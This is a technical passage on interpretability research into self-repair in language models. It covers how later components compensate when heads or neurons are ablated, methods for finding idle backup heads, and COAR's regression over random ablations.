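Ablating a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary training text, in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They used resample ablation and defined

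self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model were partly repaired in this sense. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the later changes overcompensated and the right answer's logit rose. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect barely predicted the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore give no single figure for the share restored, and the 70% from Chinchilla should not be read as a general rate.

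Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size, S. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that is left. If no other component comes after the head,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

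Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, on the 2% of tokens where that head contributed most. This figure is rough because they counted repair above 100% as 100% and negative repair as zero. The estimate also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream shrank on 91% of such tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. For another head, zero ablation could raise the right answer's logit even where the head had been supporting that answer.

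Another part of the measured repair comes from neurons that oppose earlier components. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the pair adds 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The definition above counts the other 0.7x as repair, although no other component has replaced the head's function. The ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution in this model, which the direct effect overstates.

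Often a few neurons did much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons did the repair varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most for more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes true backup from reduced opposition in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. Backup heads then contributed more, and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token the model already favours, almost stopped suppressing. When the researchers instead left the retrieval heads on but hid their output from selected later heads, the copy-suppression heads still suppressed less,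 but the backup heads did not contribute more. Backup heads must therefore respond to something besides direct input from the retrieval heads, such as changes that reach them through other components.

### Whether compensation exists without ablation

Nobody switches off parts of a language model in normal use, so training has no obvious reason to teach it to compensate when they are missing. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally damages components and so rewards networks that can cope with the damage. Rushing and Nanda warn that much self-repair may be a side effect of the abnormal states that ablation causes. The repair by normalisation looks like such a side effect. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the test.

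Rushing and Nanda also describe how backup could be part of normal operation. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running prediction, and many layers can each reduce its remaining error. If an early head leaves some of the error in place, a later head with the same ability corrects it. As evidence, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. These heads also start copying names when they receive the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of the induction heads that continue repeated sequences, so the hypothesis cannot cover every component.

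*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that compensation exists before a component is removed. The researchers tested four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal of these neurons instead of only switching them off. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

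If a later component waits for a failure and then switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump as the dose falls. If it always responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line,

contribution = own part + γ × dose.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The slope γ clearly differed from zero for 68 of 81 later components. It was negative for 52 of those, so they support the verdict more as the original signal weakens. The size of the slope correlated (0.73) with how closely the weights connected the two components, even though the researchers calculated that connection without running the model.

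These results are evidence against a sudden switch, at least for this task. Ahmad and colleagues propose that this one explanation covers self-repair in general, which is more than their evidence supports. They chose the 81 components for having output weights that favour or suppress words for "true" and "false". In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line.

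A linear response to dose also allows for backup components that contribute nothing on normal runs. If a component's own part is 1 and γ is −1, it contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 at a dose of 0. It would start contributing when an ablation weakened the signal, even though the ablation would change only its input, not the rule it follows.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the extra contribution they examined to normalisation, compared with 30% in Rushing and Nanda's study. The first figure is a share of the compensation, while the second is a share of the head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues also altered only one or two neurons, which should change the size of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head. They add that the size of the intervention varies from prompt to prompt under zero, mean and resample ablation, which may explain some of the noise in earlier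 measurements.

Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exact opposites), while layers further apart did not. The pattern was absent early in training and then grew stronger. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

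Such opposition would produce apparent self-repair when someone ablated the earlier layer. It cannot explain every case, because GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, is one of the two families without the pattern.

Training on a task can also strengthen compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on indirect-object sentences steadily increased the self-repair of one name-mover head until its behaviour changed abruptly. If self-repair were purely an artefact of the ablation method, it would not obviously grow with training, but the result covers only one head.

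The evidence suggests that the opposition from later components is part of ordinary computation, and that ablation reveals it by removing what they oppose. The rescaling also happens on every run, but it counts as compensation only because ablation shrinks the stream. The case is less settled for backup heads. They have the ability to do the work before any ablation, but on the prompts in question they may use it only when an ablation has put the model in an unusual state.

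### Finding idle backups

A backup that does nothing on normal runs has an ablation effect of zero, the same as a component that is irrelevant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based only on such measurements of the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows:

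score = size of the effect with the primary set off − size of the effect with it on.

In the two-component example, with A as the primary set, B scores 1 − 0 = 1. A component that has the same effect in both conditions scores 0. This score includes the candidate's interactions with every combination of components in the primary set, so there is no need to test those combinations separately.

Gong and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The new score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they replaced the name movers as the primary set with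 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so general disruption does not explain the result.

The 94% partly results from how Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups, which was by ablating the same three name movers and picking the heads with the largest direct effects afterwards. In a separate check that does not depend on those labels, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the heads their method had selected at their original outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. The logit difference then fell sharply. Adding the selected heads to a circuit that lacked them also reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, circuits completed this way did better than circuits completed with random heads. Researchers must still specify the primary set, so the method can find backups only for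 mechanisms that are already known.

### Predicting the effect of random ablations

Another approach ablates many components at random and looks for scores that predict the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, for component attribution via regression. For one input, it works as follows:

1. Ablate a random set of components, always the same fraction of the total.
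2. Record the model's output, here the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any wrong class.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output as a constant plus the sum of the scores of the components left on.
5. Ablate further random sets and correlate the predicted outputs with the actual ones.

The fifth step tests all the scores at once by removing components. Shah and colleagues ablated components by setting their weights to zero. The table gives average Pearson correlations on sets that the regression had not used. A weight vector here is one row of a weight matrix.

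| Model and data | Components | Fraction ablated for fitting | Correlation, by fraction ablated in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 at 5% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

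For the ImageNet network, Shah and colleagues also added up the effects of ablating each filter alone. The sums had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual results. COAR adds up fixed scores too, so its advantage comes from measuring each filter while about 1,100 others are off. But COAR's correlation of 0.65 means that its scores account for only about 42% of the variance. Interactions between filters probably cause some of the remaining variance, and so does estimation error, since 100,000 ablations are not many for fitting 22,720 scores.

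The scores predict best when the ablations are like those used to fit them. On the ImageNet network, scores fitted with 5% of the filters turned off better predicted the effects of small ablations, while scores fitted with 10% turned off better predicted the effects of large ones. The number of ablations used for fitting matters less, since using a fifth as many on CIFAR-10 lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65.

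Shah and colleagues tested the top-ranked components separately, by planting a known cause. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which half the aeroplanes had a small blue square in the corner, and the network learned to predict "aeroplane" when the square was present. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then used COAR scores from ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to choose 25 filters. Ablating these filters raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by no more than one percentage point. This showed that the behaviour depended on the chosen filters, although the planted cause was probably unusually strong, as with planted training examples.

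### Random ablations compared with retraining

COAR uses the same kind of regression as a linear datamodel, with components in place of training examples, and its test resembles the linear datamodeling score. The main practical difference is that COAR takes every measurement on one fixed model. A researcher can therefore run 100,000 ablations without training anything, whereas tests on training data usually use only a few hundred retrained models. Setting the same weights to zero always gives the same output, so perfect predictions would have a correlation of 1 with the measured outputs, whereas training noise keeps the correlation below 1 in tests that retrain.

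A model retrained on half the data is still a normally trained network, because its weights have adapted to the remaining examples. After an ablation, the remaining weights do not adapt, and each additional ablated component takes the network further from normal operation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal". Their scores predict the whole effect of setting weights to zero, including any disruption from abnormal activations. A high correlation between predicted and measured effects therefore shows that the scores predict ablations well, but not what each component contributes on a normal run.

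This limits how well the method can handle compensation. In the two-component example, A matters only when B is off. If each component is off in a fraction α of the random sets, independently of the other, the regression gives each a score of α. With α at one half, the scores equal the Shapley values and correctly predict that ablating both components lowers the output by 1. With α at 5%, each score is 0.05, and the predicted effect of ablating both is only 0.1.

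This error would hardly affect the result of the held-out test in a large network, because only one random set in 400 turns off both components. If a component has several backups, a random set is far less likely to turn them all off together, much as a random half of the training data almost never omits every copy of a common example. Ablating more components at once would turn off a component and its backups together more often, but the measurements would come from a more heavily damaged network.
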